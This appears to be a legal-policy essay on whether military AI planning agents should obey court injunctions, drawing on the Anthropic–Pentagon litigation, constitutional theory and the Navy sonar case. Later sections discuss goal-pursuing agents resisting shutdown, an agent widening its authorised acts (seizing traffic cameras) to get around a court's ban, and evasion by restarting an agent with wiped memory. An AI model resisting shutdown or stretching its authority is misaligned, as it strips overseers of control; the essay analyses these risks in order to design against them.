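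The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government on September 25. The courts reached different results largely because the statutes differ. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in Lin's case concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, the law in the Washington case, covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that it requires no hostile intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the statute does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

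On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still undecided two days later, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*. Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Lin's injunction and the D.C. Circuit's ruling both remain in effect, and the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

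### What a supplier can build in

The litigation also produced an unusually detailed account of how much control an AI company keeps over a model that the military is using. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model after supplying it to the department or a main contractor. The company cannot see what the department asks Claude to do. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful activity, but Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read. The two remaining bans were contract terms that the company had no technical means of enforcing.

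Anthropic therefore could not comply if a judge ordered it to stop Claude from planning a patrol. The system would have to be built to obey courts before it reached the unit. The supplier could train the model to do so, or the department could build the requirement into the software that connects the model to the drones.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes the first route risky for a supplier that acts alone. The majority held that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company never altered the model again. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse functions "the Department deems contractually authorized and necessary". He added that the company's motives did not matter.

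If a supplier trained a planning agent to stop when a court forbids a patrol, and the department had not asked for this, the department could object that the model was designed to refuse work the department considered authorised. The supplier could answer that a contract for lawful uses never authorised a patrol in breach of an injunction. That seems a good answer when nobody disputes the order. But Katsas's wording gives weight to what the department "deems" authorised, and a department appealing an injunction presumably thinks the patrol is lawful. No court has decided such a case. Henderson's reading would protect a supplier that disclosed the feature.

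If the department itself asked for the feature, this problem would mostly disappear. The presidential memorandum restricts what companies can do without federal approval, but it does not stop the government from buying a system that obeys court judgments. Congress could also require one. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a more modest 2026 bill, which deals with incident reporting by large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon. Such reports might help a judge find out that a system had kept operating after a court order to stop, if the law counted this as an incident.

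Some of the Pentagon's objections to Anthropic would also apply to courts. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, said its leaders had expected the military to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the bans. Officers who object to waiting for a company's permission during an operation will also object to waiting for a judge's. Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" applies less well to federal judges, who are also unelected but, unlike a software company, have constitutional authority to decide cases against the government. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticised Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses, but agreed with her that invoking national security cannot end judicial review. Someone who holds that position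 could reject a supplier's limits and still accept a machine that stops in response to court judgments.

The department may also be unable to tell whether a model has such a feature. Fortune (2026) reports that in July government lawyers said AI models were so "staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department could not evaluate them. If so, the department could not confirm that a model would obey a judgment, or that nobody had trained it to stop obeying. But Lin noted that the department and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for use, so the lawyers' claim may be too strong.

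OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was writing about his company's main rival on the day Anthropic lost the goodwill of its largest military customer, so his opinion is weak evidence of what the layer does.

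The table sets out how the main instruments deal with courts and who applies each one.

| Instrument | Does it deal with court orders? | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Not among the rules that the official summary lists for operators | Commanders, operators and senior reviewers |
| Presidential memorandum NSPM-11 (2026) | No. It requires compliance with applicable law, and nobody can sue on the memorandum itself | The Secretary of War and other agency heads |
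| "Any lawful use" contract terms (2026) | Not by name, though an injunction affects which uses are lawful | The department first, and a court if somebody sues |
| Anthropic's two remaining limits on Pentagon use | No. They cover lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans | Anthropic, by contract only |

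## Which courts and which rulings would count?

If the Pentagon bought a planning agent that obeys courts, its engineers would have to specify what the agent should obey. The obvious candidate is a judgment addressed to the agent's own commanders. It could also follow the reasoning in past judicial opinions, or act on its own prediction of what a court would decide if somebody sued. These options differ greatly in how much the agent would have to work out for itself.

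### Judgments, opinions and predictions

If a judgment forbids the Secretary of Defense to patrol a city, the drone unit's planning agent faces fairly narrow questions, such as whether a particular flight counts as a patrol. If nobody has sued over that city but the agent has read Breyer's opinion on Los Angeles, it would have to answer questions that lawyers can argue about for months: whether the two deployments are alike, which of Breyer's reasons were essential to his ruling, and whether other judges agree with him.

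American law arguably gives judgments and opinions different force as well. William Baude argued in *The Judgment Power* (2008) that only the judgment binds, while the opinion explains the grounds for it and helps other people plan. Early American judges often gave their reasons aloud and wrote nothing down, so it is hard to believe that the framers meant opinions to have the force of law. Larry Alexander and Frederick Schauer think that somebody must have the last word on legal questions, and that all officials must therefore treat the Supreme Court's majority opinions as law. Even on their view, a trial judge's opinion like Breyer's would not bind the whole executive.

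Deferring to opinions would also give individual judges much more influence than deferring to judgments, because a judgment affects only the parties to one case. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single trial judge could change how every law-following AI reads the law.

They give more attention to having the agent predict what a court would decide. If an agent relied on its own legal reasoning, it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and acting on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. Prediction ties the agent to a human authority that people already accept. But many rules that bind the executive are unlikely ever to come before a court, so the agent would have nothing to predict. A capable agent might also influence the result it was predicting. It could expect to win because it planned to hide evidence, intimidate a juror or persuade the president to issue a pardon,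 and none of that would make its conduct legal.

O'Keefe and colleagues think these problems may be solvable. Federal judges already make similar predictions when they apply state law that the state's own courts have left unclear. They estimate how the state's highest court would rule, but they are not allowed to base the estimate on a belief that one of its judges takes bribes. An AI agent could work under the same restriction.

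That would deal with cheating but not close cases. Breyer found that earlier rulings gave no clear answer about the Los Angeles patrols, so an honest agent might have put the chance of an injunction at 55 percent. Somebody would have to decide whether that is high enough to ground the drones. The agent no longer needs such a threshold once a judge has issued the injunction.

Some judgments, however, do not give anyone an order. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Court Orders Against the Executive Branch* (2025) separates injunctions, which are addressed to officials, from rulings that act on a policy. A judge can declare a policy unlawful, suspend it while the case continues, or set it aside (vacatur), but cannot use contempt to enforce these rulings.

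A machine that responded only to injunctions would therefore keep flying after a judge had set aside the memorandum that created its unit. To avoid this, it would have to trace the legal authority for each flight and detect when that authority had ended. Starting with injunctions seems safer. If the government continues a policy that a judge has set aside, the judge can add an injunction, and the machine would respond to that.

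Even so, waiting for an injunction leaves a gap before the judge rules. Baude and colleagues point to precedent for holding a party in contempt for otherwise legal acts that would frustrate an order the court might still make. In their view, the deportation flights that left during an emergency hearing seem to fit that description. A commander who hurried to finish a patrol before the judge ruled might also be in contempt, but there would be no order yet to restrict his drones.

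### Does the executive have to obey?

If a president were legally free to ignore a judgment, a military AI that enforced it against him would impose on him a duty he did not have. Whether he has that freedom depends on how far one accepts departmentalism, the view that each branch of government may interpret the Constitution for itself. *Can Trump Defy the Supreme Court?* describes a dominant version, in which the president must respect the judgment in a particular case but need not follow the court's reasoning elsewhere. Under a stronger version, he need not comply with the judgment either. Under the rival view, judicial supremacy, the courts' interpretation of the law binds every branch.

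Baude's position is close to the dominant version. He argues that the Constitution gave federal courts the power to decide cases conclusively, and that lawyers of the founding era understood a judgment to bind the parties even if the court got the law or the facts wrong. The loser can appeal, but once the appeals are over, the mistake stands, because the legal system gains more from ending the dispute than from correcting the mistake. The president cannot reopen the case either, though he may still read the Constitution differently from the courts when he vetoes a bill or pardons a prisoner.

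Michael Paulsen, also a law professor, calls this combination incoherent in *The President and the Myth of Judicial Supremacy* (2018). He starts from the standard argument for letting courts strike down statutes. Judges swear to uphold the Constitution, so when a statute conflicts with it, they must follow the Constitution. The president swears an oath too, and the courts are no more his superiors than Congress is. Paulsen argues that if the president concludes in good faith that a judgment is unlawful, he must therefore refuse to carry it out.

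Paulsen illustrates this with an imaginary law that makes criticizing the government a capital crime. The courts uphold the law and sentence him to death. Most people would say the president may pardon him or decline to prosecute the next critic. Paulsen asks why the president should have to execute him merely because a court has already entered judgment in his case.

The example is powerful partly because it involves killing somebody. A judgment that grounds drones requires the executive to use less force, and a president who refuses it claims a right to keep doing what a court has forbidden. Paulsen accepts that his theory applies to such cases. The one historical example he has found is Lincoln's refusal in 1861 to honour Chief Justice Taney's ruling on a man's detention. Taney was acting as a circuit judge at the time, so *Can Trump Defy the Supreme Court?* can maintain that no president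 has defied a judgment of the Supreme Court itself.

Paulsen also admits that a bad president could abuse the power, and says that the president at the time of writing seemed especially unfit to hold it. He replies that courts abuse their power too, and that Congress can impeach a president who goes too far. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *The President's Duty To Obey Court Judgments* objects that such a veto would make the executive both prosecutor and final court of appeal. This objection seems right for armed operations in particular, because impeachment takes a long time, and a president who controlled the drones in the meantime would have a large advantage over the people trying to remove him.

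Gary Lawson and Christopher Moore take a third position, that the president may refuse only judgments that are clearly wrong. Baude answers that the historical exceptions concerned the form of a judgment, especially the court's power to issue it, and never let the executive reconsider the merits. A "clear error" test would be the worst option for a machine, because the machine would have to redo the judge's work before deciding whether to obey.

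Before the Supreme Court in 2025, the Solicitor General, who argues the government's cases there, told five justices that the government would respect the court's judgments and its opinions. Baude and colleagues call this perhaps the broadest concession of its kind the executive has ever made. But it covers only the Supreme Court's rulings, and an order to stop a patrol will usually come from a trial judge.

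Even if Paulsen is right, the power he describes belongs to the president, not to an officer in charge of twenty drones. A military AI could therefore obey courts over every commander except the president, and accept his personal refusal to comply if he recorded it under his own name. This would fit Paulsen's view and prevent a good deal of quiet disobedience by lower-ranking officers, but it would not stop a president who was willing to sign the refusal.

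### Courts without jurisdiction

Baude makes an exception: a judgment binds nobody if the court lacked jurisdiction, meaning legal authority over both the kind of case and the people involved. He writes that if a federal trial court in California tried to hold a president's impeachment trial, its verdict would have no force.

The difficulty is who decides whether a court had jurisdiction. Under modern doctrine, a court's finding that it has jurisdiction generally stands, even if mistaken, so long as the parties fully and fairly argued the point. Baude finds it "constitutionally fishy" for a court to settle the limits of its own power. He tentatively suggests that an official who doubts a court's jurisdiction could refuse to comply, and a second lawsuit could then decide whether the first court had jurisdiction. The official might doubt the second court's jurisdiction too, but Baude expects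 the question to get easier with each round.

Presidents have favored this exception. Baude (2013) recounts in *Jurisdiction and Constitutional Crisis* that Jefferson devised a jurisdictional theory to avoid complying with rulings against his trade embargo, and that most of the Lincoln administration's arguments against Taney were jurisdictional. Franklin Roosevelt planned for the possibility that the Supreme Court would rule against him in a dispute over $10,000 owed on a government bond. He would then claim sovereign immunity against other bondholders' lawsuits, which deprives courts of jurisdiction over suits the government hasn't consented to. Baude finds this history reassuring because the presidents were still arguing within the law. The examples also suggest that a determined administration can nearly always find a jurisdictional argument.

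Its lawyers could put that argument to a planning agent in a ten-page memo. If the agent was free to weigh the memo, it would be using one side's arguments to judge whether the order it had just received was valid. Even if it did this competently, it would hardly be a neutral judge, because its commander would choose what it read and could try again with a better memo if the first one failed.

The agent could avoid this only by leaving the decision to others. Engineers could give it a fixed list of courts whose injunctions count, and have it presume that a listed court has jurisdiction until a court with power over the case rules otherwise. This reverses Baude's order, because the drones would land first and the second ruling would decide whether they could fly again. A listed court that lacked jurisdiction could then halt a lawful patrol for hours or days, whereas under Baude's scheme an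 unlawful patrol would continue until a second court had ruled. His impeachment example would not be a problem for the listed-court design, since a bogus verdict against the president contains no instruction about drones.

### Genuine orders that contain mistakes

The Supreme Court took a similar position on people in *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967). The Colorado Lawyer's *No One Is Above the Law* (2026) recounts that Birmingham, Alabama, obtained a state court injunction against civil rights marches in 1963. Martin Luther King Jr. and other leaders marched anyway because they believed the injunction was unconstitutional, and they were jailed for contempt. The justices ruled, five to four, that people must ordinarily obey even an arguably invalid injunction until a court suspends, changes or reverses it. "No man can be judge in his own case," the majority wrote. It left open whether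 people must obey an injunction from a court that plainly lacks jurisdiction.

The four dissenters thought the injunction so obviously unconstitutional that nobody should have had to obey it. Their objection is strong when applied to protesters, who may lose the only week in which a march would have mattered. It is weaker for a government, which has lawyers on call and can ask a higher court for a stay the same day. It is weaker still for a machine, which has no rights that obedience would violate, although stopping it may harm people who depended on it.

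A genuine ruling can contain serious errors, as a recent order from Mississippi shows. On July 20, 2025, Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order against a state law that bans diversity programmes in public schools. Vance and Bose (2026), in *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*, report that the order misquoted the state law and referred to a case that does not exist. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* adds that it named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties. In a reply to the committee's chairman, Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI tool, to help with the draft, and that his staff had filed the draft by mistake before anyone had reviewed it. He replaced the order three days later and removed the original from public view.

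The order came from Wingate's court, so a check of its source would have passed it. Mississippi's lawyers asked the judge to clarify, as *Walker* recommends. For a machine, some of the errors would matter much more than others. A system that acts only on the judgment could ignore the invented case, which is part of the reasoning. One of the lawyers who had sued made a similar point on appeal, telling the judges that AI had not told Wingate to grant the order.

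The names of the parties determine whom an injunction binds. If a judge meant to restrain the Secretary of Defense but the order named the Secretary of Agriculture, a planning agent that applied the text literally would treat its patrol as still permitted. A soldier would probably notice the mistake and ask about it. The agent could likewise pause the patrol and have the government's lawyers request a correction. It should not have a general licence to disregard orders that contain mistakes, because a commander could then use any typing error as a reason to ignore an order. Software designed to catch forged orders might also reject a genuine one because it cites a case that does not exist.

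In October 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026), the appeals court called Wingate's restraining order a "botch job" and sent the case to a different judge. It also threw out the preliminary injunction he had issued in August 2025. A machine that followed the *Walker* rule would have obeyed that injunction for some fourteen months before a higher court found it wrong. Such a delay is ordinary in litigation over a classroom law, but it would do much more harm to a military that had lost the use of a unit for that long.

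### Whom an order protects

A court's judgment settles the rights of only the parties to the case. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled for the Cherokee Nation's side against Georgia in *Worcester v. Georgia*. Georgia defied the ruling, President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce it, and the Cherokee eventually lost their land. Baude and colleagues note that the federal government was not a party to the decree. A federal army of machines that obeyed only judgments against its own commanders would therefore not have enforced the ruling either.

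The same limit applies to the people who benefit from a judgment. In 2015, when four Virginians challenged federal health insurance subsidies, Baude suggested in a newspaper article that if the government lost, it could comply for those four and keep paying subsidies for everyone else. National Review (2015) mocked this as a "Get Out of Jail Free" card. But the idea that courts should help only those who sue has since gained support, especially among critics of universal injunctions, which stop the government from applying a policy to anyone. The Supreme Court restricted such injunctions in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), limiting relief to the parties.

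A planning agent would need information on whom an order protects as well as whom it binds. Suppose three residents of a city sue over a military unit's drone cameras and win an injunction that protects only them. The unit may still film their neighbours, so to comply, the agent would need the three residents' addresses and perhaps their photographs. Holding that information in a military surveillance system is close to what they sued to prevent.

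A drone can rarely film a street while avoiding one house on it. A judge could fully protect the three plaintiffs by closing the whole street to the drones, which would incidentally protect the neighbours too. An order with limits drawn on a map would suit a machine much better than one that listed people. Such an order is even simpler to write when a state sues, as California did, because the judge can define the protection by territory. A judge who knew that software would read the order would have good reason to write it this way, and Rule 65(d) already requires reasonable detail.

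### The president's power to interpret the law

Congress could require the executive to use AI that obeys the law. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether such a statute would intrude on the president's own authority, but they don't answer the question. The president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the whole executive branch, though the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel usually does this. A law-following AI might reject one of those interpretations and refuse to act on it.

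The objection is strongest against the broad version of the proposal. If no court has ruled and the Office of Legal Counsel has approved the patrols, a machine that grounds the drones based on its own reading of the Posse Comitatus Act overrides the people whose job is to settle such questions within the executive branch. It is unclear where software would get the authority to do that.

A statute that covered only court judgments would intrude much less. Under the dominant form of departmentalism, the president may interpret the law for himself but must obey a judgment against him, so he would lose no power he was entitled to. Baude's theory makes an exception for judgments that a court had no jurisdiction to issue, which leaves a small conflict. Paulsen would see a large one. He also believes that a president must refuse to carry out statutes he considers unconstitutional, so on his theory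 a president who objected to the requirement on those grounds could decline to install the feature.

Congress might avoid part of this fight through its control of money. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can forbid agencies to spend funds for particular purposes. Congress could therefore refuse to pay for armed AI that ignores injunctions. A president might challenge that condition too, but buying the drones without an appropriation would be harder than ignoring a design rule.

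### Foreign and international courts

A drone unit abroad might receive an order from a court of the country it is flying over. Baude's argument does not cover such an order, because it rests on the part of the US Constitution that creates the federal courts, and he expressly sets state and foreign courts aside. Drones that obeyed every court in the world would be easy to defeat, since a hostile government could have one of its own judges order them grounded.

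International courts raise a different problem, because their rulings may not be addressed to anyone in the unit's chain of command. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states and can order provisional measures, which are steps a state must take while the case continues. Such an order might require a government to prevent a certain kind of harm without mentioning any unit or operation, so someone would have to work out what it meant for a particular patrol. The International Criminal Court deals with individuals. A warrant for a defence minister's arrest would not forbid any particular flight. A machine could act on it only by refusing to work for the minister or by helping to seize him, and both go far beyond obeying an injunction.

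Engineers could leave international rulings to national courts. If a domestic judge ordered the armed forces to carry one out, the AI would treat that order like any other domestic injunction. The AI would then need to recognize fewer courts, but this would not protect foreigners whose only recourse is an international court whose rulings the country's own judges will not enforce.

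## Should a court order only stop the machine, or also command it?

Once engineers have a list of courts whose injunctions count, they have to decide how much control an injunction has over the machine. In a weak design, the planning agent would tell its commander about the injunction and keep the drones flying. In a very strong one, it would do whatever the judge required, including things no commander had told it to do. The table lists four designs, from weakest to strongest, for a drone unit that a court has ordered to stop its patrols.

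| Design | What the agent does | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Tells its operators about the order and continues the patrols | Nobody needs to, because the commander keeps full control |
| Pause | Suspends the patrols until a named person confirms that they may go on | The named person |
| Refuse | Recalls the drones and starts no forbidden flight while the order stands | Only a court, by lifting or changing the order |
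| Carry out | Does what the court requires, even if nobody in the chain of command has ordered it | Only a court |

The reporting design is useful because an agent that shows the commander the order and records when he opened it deprives him of the excuse that he had no notice of it. But the record helps only if a judge can obtain it. The Lawfare agenda lists as an open problem how judges can be confident that they have accurate information about the executive's use of AI. It also raises the idea of systems that send automatic updates to congressional committees. An agent could send a similar report to the court, though the patrols would continue in the meantime.

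The pausing design depends on who the named person is. If it is the officer already running the patrols, he confirms and the drones take off again. A superior or a military lawyer would have to sign a decision to continue despite a judge's order, and some officials who would ignore a violation might not approve one in writing. The designers also have to decide what happens if nobody answers, because the patrols would resume without anyone's approval if the pause expired after an hour, and a pause that never expired would amount to a refusal.

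In the refusing design, an officer cannot restart the patrols by instructing the machine, but he could still send soldiers to patrol on foot. A technician with access to the software could also remove the check. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss making this kind of tampering harder by building controls into the chips that AI agents run on, so that the chips would not support an uncertified agent.

Human soldiers already have a limited right to disobey orders. *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (Grimal and Pollard, 2021) compares the American and German rules. An American soldier may disobey an order only if the act is clearly unlawful. Germany goes further and requires orders to be compatible with human dignity and of "use for service". If a judge had just forbidden a unit to fly a patrol, an order to continue it would probably be clearly unlawful even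 under the American rule. A machine designed to refuse that order would therefore not have much more latitude than a soldier.

Designing the AI to carry out court orders is a much bigger step. Suppose a court orders the government to bring back a man it wrongly deported, and an AI agent controls a military transport plane. To comply, the agent would have to choose a route, use fuel that another mission may need and land in a foreign country, without an officer's approval. The judge probably hasn't specified these details. The agent would also face the same shortages of money and information as the agencies in Parrillo's study.

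A machine that carries out court commands would also be harder to switch off safely. O'Keefe and colleagues note a concern among AI safety researchers that systems built to pursue goals may resist attempts to correct or halt them. An agent with the goal of carrying out a judge's command may have a reason to resist, because it can't finish the task if somebody shuts it down. This seems reason enough to let a court order stop the machine but not command it.

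### The permission rule

The refusing design can be written as a short rule. Let A be the set of acts that the chain of command has authorised, and let F be the set of acts that at least one live order forbids. A live order is one that comes from a listed court, is genuine and is currently in effect. The set of acts the machine may perform, P, is then

P = A − F

or, in words, an act is permitted only if the chain of command has authorised it and no live order forbids it.

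Because P is always contained in A, a judge can take options away from the commander but cannot add any. If the commander has authorised nothing, A is empty and no court order can launch a drone. Lifting an order gives the machine back only what the commander had authorised. An order that requires an act has no effect on P, and the humans it names have to carry it out.

For the same reason, a forged order could ground the unit but could not make the drones attack anyone.

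Some orders that require an act can be rewritten as conditions. If a judge orders the unit to have a human observer watch every flight, the machine can't provide the observer, but it can refuse any flight without one. The commander must then supply an observer or give up the flight. A machine designed only to refuse can therefore enforce many orders that seem at first to need a machine designed to carry them out.

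The rule depends on authorisations being specific. If the commander has authorised "surveillance of the city" and a court forbids drone patrols, a capable agent might take over the city's traffic cameras to get the same footage. That could fall inside A, the authorised acts, and outside F, the forbidden ones. The designers would have to limit A to acts that a human actually considered, and the agent shouldn't be allowed to widen it to make up for what the court has forbidden.

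The rule must not apply to a human instruction to stand down or shut off. Such an instruction withdraws the authorisation, which empties A, and the machine never checks it against F. A court order that only forbids things can't conflict with a shutdown, since a drone that is switched off can't violate a ban on patrols. A conflict is possible if a judge has ordered the unit to keep doing something, such as guarding a group of witnesses. Even then the machine should shut off when told to, because otherwise anyone who could produce a suitable order, or persuade the machine that one existed, could give it a reason to resist its operators. The judge can hold the person who gave the instruction in contempt.

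A commander could also try to evade a court order by shutting the agent down and restarting it with an empty memory. The list of court orders in force therefore has to survive a restart.

### From Arkin's governor to language models

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, designed the best-known early filter of this kind in the late 2000s. His "ethical governor" sits between a military robot's decision to use lethal force and its weapon. It applies prohibitions and obligations drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. The robot may fire only if firing breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. A human operator can override the governor, and takes responsibility for doing so.

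The permission rule has nearly the same structure as Arkin's design, with the commander's authorisation in place of the obligations. The main difference is the override, which in Arkin's design lets a human correct a machine that has misjudged a target. If a commander could override a court order in the same way, the refusing design would become the pausing design, with the commander as the named person.

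Arkin's constraints also had to be in the robot's software before the mission, but a restraining order can arrive during one. A language model could read the order and propose new entries for F. O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to keep up with changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases. The filter that blocks forbidden acts could remain as simple and rigid as Arkin's, and engineers could test it separately from the model.

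Grimal and Pollard also divide the work among separate parts. In their "robot rules of engagement", several independent systems each make a single determination about an order, such as whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate. Their machine would refuse many more orders than one that obeys courts. It would check for signs that the commander had acted out of revenge or self-preservation, and if it found them, it could reject an order that complied with the law of war. They apply this test to nuclear launches and compare it to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which takes over from a pilot who has raised the nose too far.

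The comparison also gives a reason for caution, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote, because a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet in 2019. A machine that judges its commander's motives can malfunction in many more ways than one that checks a flight against a list of prohibitions. The paper also assumes that future military AI will be capable enough to count, at first sight, as "conscious", an assumption the permission rule does not need.

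### A real order: whales and naval sonar

No court has yet written an injunction for an armed AI system to apply, but American judges have written detailed ones for warships. The best example comes from a dispute that the U.S. Supreme Court decided in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). The Navy planned 14 training exercises off southern California in which ships would hunt submarines with active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and detects the echoes. Environmental groups argued that the sound injured whales and other marine mammals, and that the Navy should have prepared a full environmental impact statement first.

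The trial judge, Florence-Marie Cooper, initially banned the sonar in the remaining exercises. That would have been the easiest order for a machine to apply, but the appeals court found it too broad and told her to set conditions for the exercises to go ahead. According to Fletcher, who wrote a later appeals opinion in the case, Cooper toured a destroyer, the USS *Milius*, to learn how sonar training worked before she issued a new injunction in January 2008.

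The new injunction had six conditions. Two restricted where the Navy could use sonar, by banning it within 12 miles of the coast and limiting it in narrow "choke points". Software could apply these by checking the ship's position against a map. The Navy did not contest them, or the conditions on extra monitoring by lookouts and on sonar lowered from helicopters. It did contest the last two, which required it to shut down the sonar when someone spotted a marine mammal within 2,200 yards of a vessel, and to cut the sonar's power by 6 decibels during "significant surface ducting". Surface ducting occurs when differences in water temperature trap sound near the surface and make it travel further. The government's lawyer stressed at the U.S. Supreme Court (2008) that the power cut applied whether or not any animals were present.

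The shutdown condition fits the permission rule as a ban on transmitting while a known marine mammal is within 2,200 yards, although it reads like a command to do something. The 6-decibel power cut becomes a ban on transmitting above about a quarter of the original power. A sonar controller could apply both limits without being able to start an exercise that no officer had authorised.

It would still need information that the order doesn't supply. Someone would have to define how strong surface ducting must be to count as "significant". The shutdown also depends on someone spotting the animal. Beaked whales dive deep and spend little time at the surface, so human lookouts will miss many of them. A machine with better sensors would detect more whales and have to shut down more often under the same order. A captain who wanted fewer interruptions could switch some of the sensors off, so an order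 written for machines would need to specify which sensors must be running.

The Navy objected that the conditions would ruin its training. In February 2008 the appeals court upheld the injunction but temporarily softened the two contested conditions (Ninth Circuit, *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Winter*, 2008). The 2,200-yard shutdown remained the general rule. At a "critical point in the exercise", however, the Navy only had to cut power by 6 decibels when a mammal came within 1,000 metres and by 10 decibels within 500 metres, and shut the sonar down within 200 metres. The admiral overseeing the exercise or the commander of the ship had discretion to decide when such a point had been reached.

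That exception would give a machine's commander a limited, court-approved override. If he declared the moment critical, the machine would record the declaration and switch to the looser limits, but it would still shut down at 200 metres. A judge could later see from the record if an officer had declared every hour of an exercise critical. Judges can evidently combine a firm prohibition with room for military judgment, so the designers of a refusing machine would not need to build in a general override of their own.

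Other parts of the order would be awkward for software. The injunction exempted dolphins and porpoises that seemed to be intentionally following a ship to play in its bow wave, so a machine would have to guess at a dolphin's intentions. The appeals court also mixed yards with metres, giving some safety distances in metres that the U.S. Supreme Court gave in yards. A sailor would hardly notice, but 1,000 yards is about 86 metres shorter than 1,000 metres.

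In November 2008 the Supreme Court threw out both contested conditions. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the public interest in realistic training plainly outweighed the plaintiffs' interests, though he added that military interests do not always prevail. Justice Stephen Breyer agreed that the evidence did not support Cooper's versions, but would have kept the appeals court's softer versions in force until the Navy finished its environmental study. The two conditions were the most precise terms in the injunction, but their precision did not protect them, because the majority thought they demanded too much of the Navy.

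### Orders too vague for a machine

The plaintiffs had originally asked for a much looser order, which the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California recorded as a ban on the sonar until the Navy adopted measures that would "substantially lessen the likelihood of serious injury and death to marine life". If Cooper had used that wording in the order, a machine would have had to decide which measures counted and how large a reduction was substantial. The experts in the case could not even agree on how many animals the exercises would harm.

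The specificity requirement in Rule 65(d)(1) is supposed to prevent such orders. The rule also bars a judge from describing the forbidden acts by referring to the complaint or another document. This ban would help a machine, which could find everything it needs in one text. But what counts as "reasonable" detail depends on the reader. Human officials can ask a lawyer what a judge probably meant and draw on a general sense of what the lawsuit was about.

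Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's 2019 article on legal remedies for robots, which O'Keefe and colleagues quote, gives the example of a court that orders a robot not to take race into account. Any official would understand the order, but a program that never receives data on race may still rely on home addresses, which often reveal it. To comply, an engineer would have to know whether the judge meant to forbid the input or the effect. Language models may be able to do much of the translation that Lemley and Casey expected programmers to do, but they can't determine which one the judge meant if the judge never decided.

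One solution is to combine two of the designs. The agent would refuse flights that the order clearly forbids and pause before doubtful ones, such as a flight around a federal courthouse when the injunction still allows the protection of federal property. A named government lawyer would have to decide in writing whether the doubtful flight may go ahead. The lawyer could still adopt a strained reading of the order, but the judge would have a written decision to examine and a person to question.

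Judges may not have time to write a precise order in an urgent case. The plaintiffs in the sonar case asked for an injunction in June 2007, and Cooper issued the detailed version more than six months later, after briefing, an appeal and a tour of a ship. A judge who has to rule on an armed deployment within hours will probably forbid the whole operation and refine the order later. Such an order is easy for a machine to apply but burdens the military, so it is important that the machine can stop without doing harm.

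### When stopping is harmful

The permission rule treats doing nothing as always permitted, so it is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Navy officers told the courts that abrupt stops were disruptive even in training, because a scenario could take several days to develop and each extra shutdown could waste days of work. One admiral said that constantly stopping and starting the sonar would make commanders "lose awareness of the tactical situation".

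The appeals court was sceptical because the Navy had already shut its sonar down 27 times during eight earlier exercises. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted the Navy's explanation that its crews had done so only at moments that did not matter tactically. The Navy wanted to win its case, though, and it was predicting the effects of new limits it had little experience with. NRDC's *Judge Issues Temporary, Partial Stay in Sonar Case* (2008), a press release from the lead plaintiff, says that Cooper temporarily lifted the shutdown requirement two weeks after imposing it. Still, the officers' distinction between voluntary and ordered shutdowns is plausible, because a captain who stops voluntarily can choose a good moment, while a machine that obeys a court has to stop whenever the order arrives or its conditions are met.

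Outside training, stopping at the wrong moment could kill people. The simplest case is a drone in flight, which could fall on someone if it cut its engines to comply with an order. It has to keep flying until it can land, and its route home may cross the area the judge has closed. The order should therefore permit the shortest safe flight out. If it doesn't mention one, the drone should assume that the judge did not want a crash and treat that flight as permitted.

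A defensive battery under attack is a harder case. Suppose a court orders the military to cease all automated operations in a region, and the order reaches a rocket-defense system when rockets are already in the air. If the system shut down at once, the rockets could kill the people below. It could hand control to human operators, but they may be too slow to intercept anything. It could also intercept the rockets already on its radar and then shut down, but that would leave people exposed to the next salvo. If a system's only job is to intercept incoming weapons, it may be best to keep it running unless an order names it specifically.

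An exception for self-defence is also a loophole. A commander could describe a patrol as protection for his own soldiers, and almost any armed unit in a hostile city can claim to face a threat. The exception would be harder to abuse if it applied only to threats the machine's sensors can detect, such as a rocket in flight, and ended when the threat ended.

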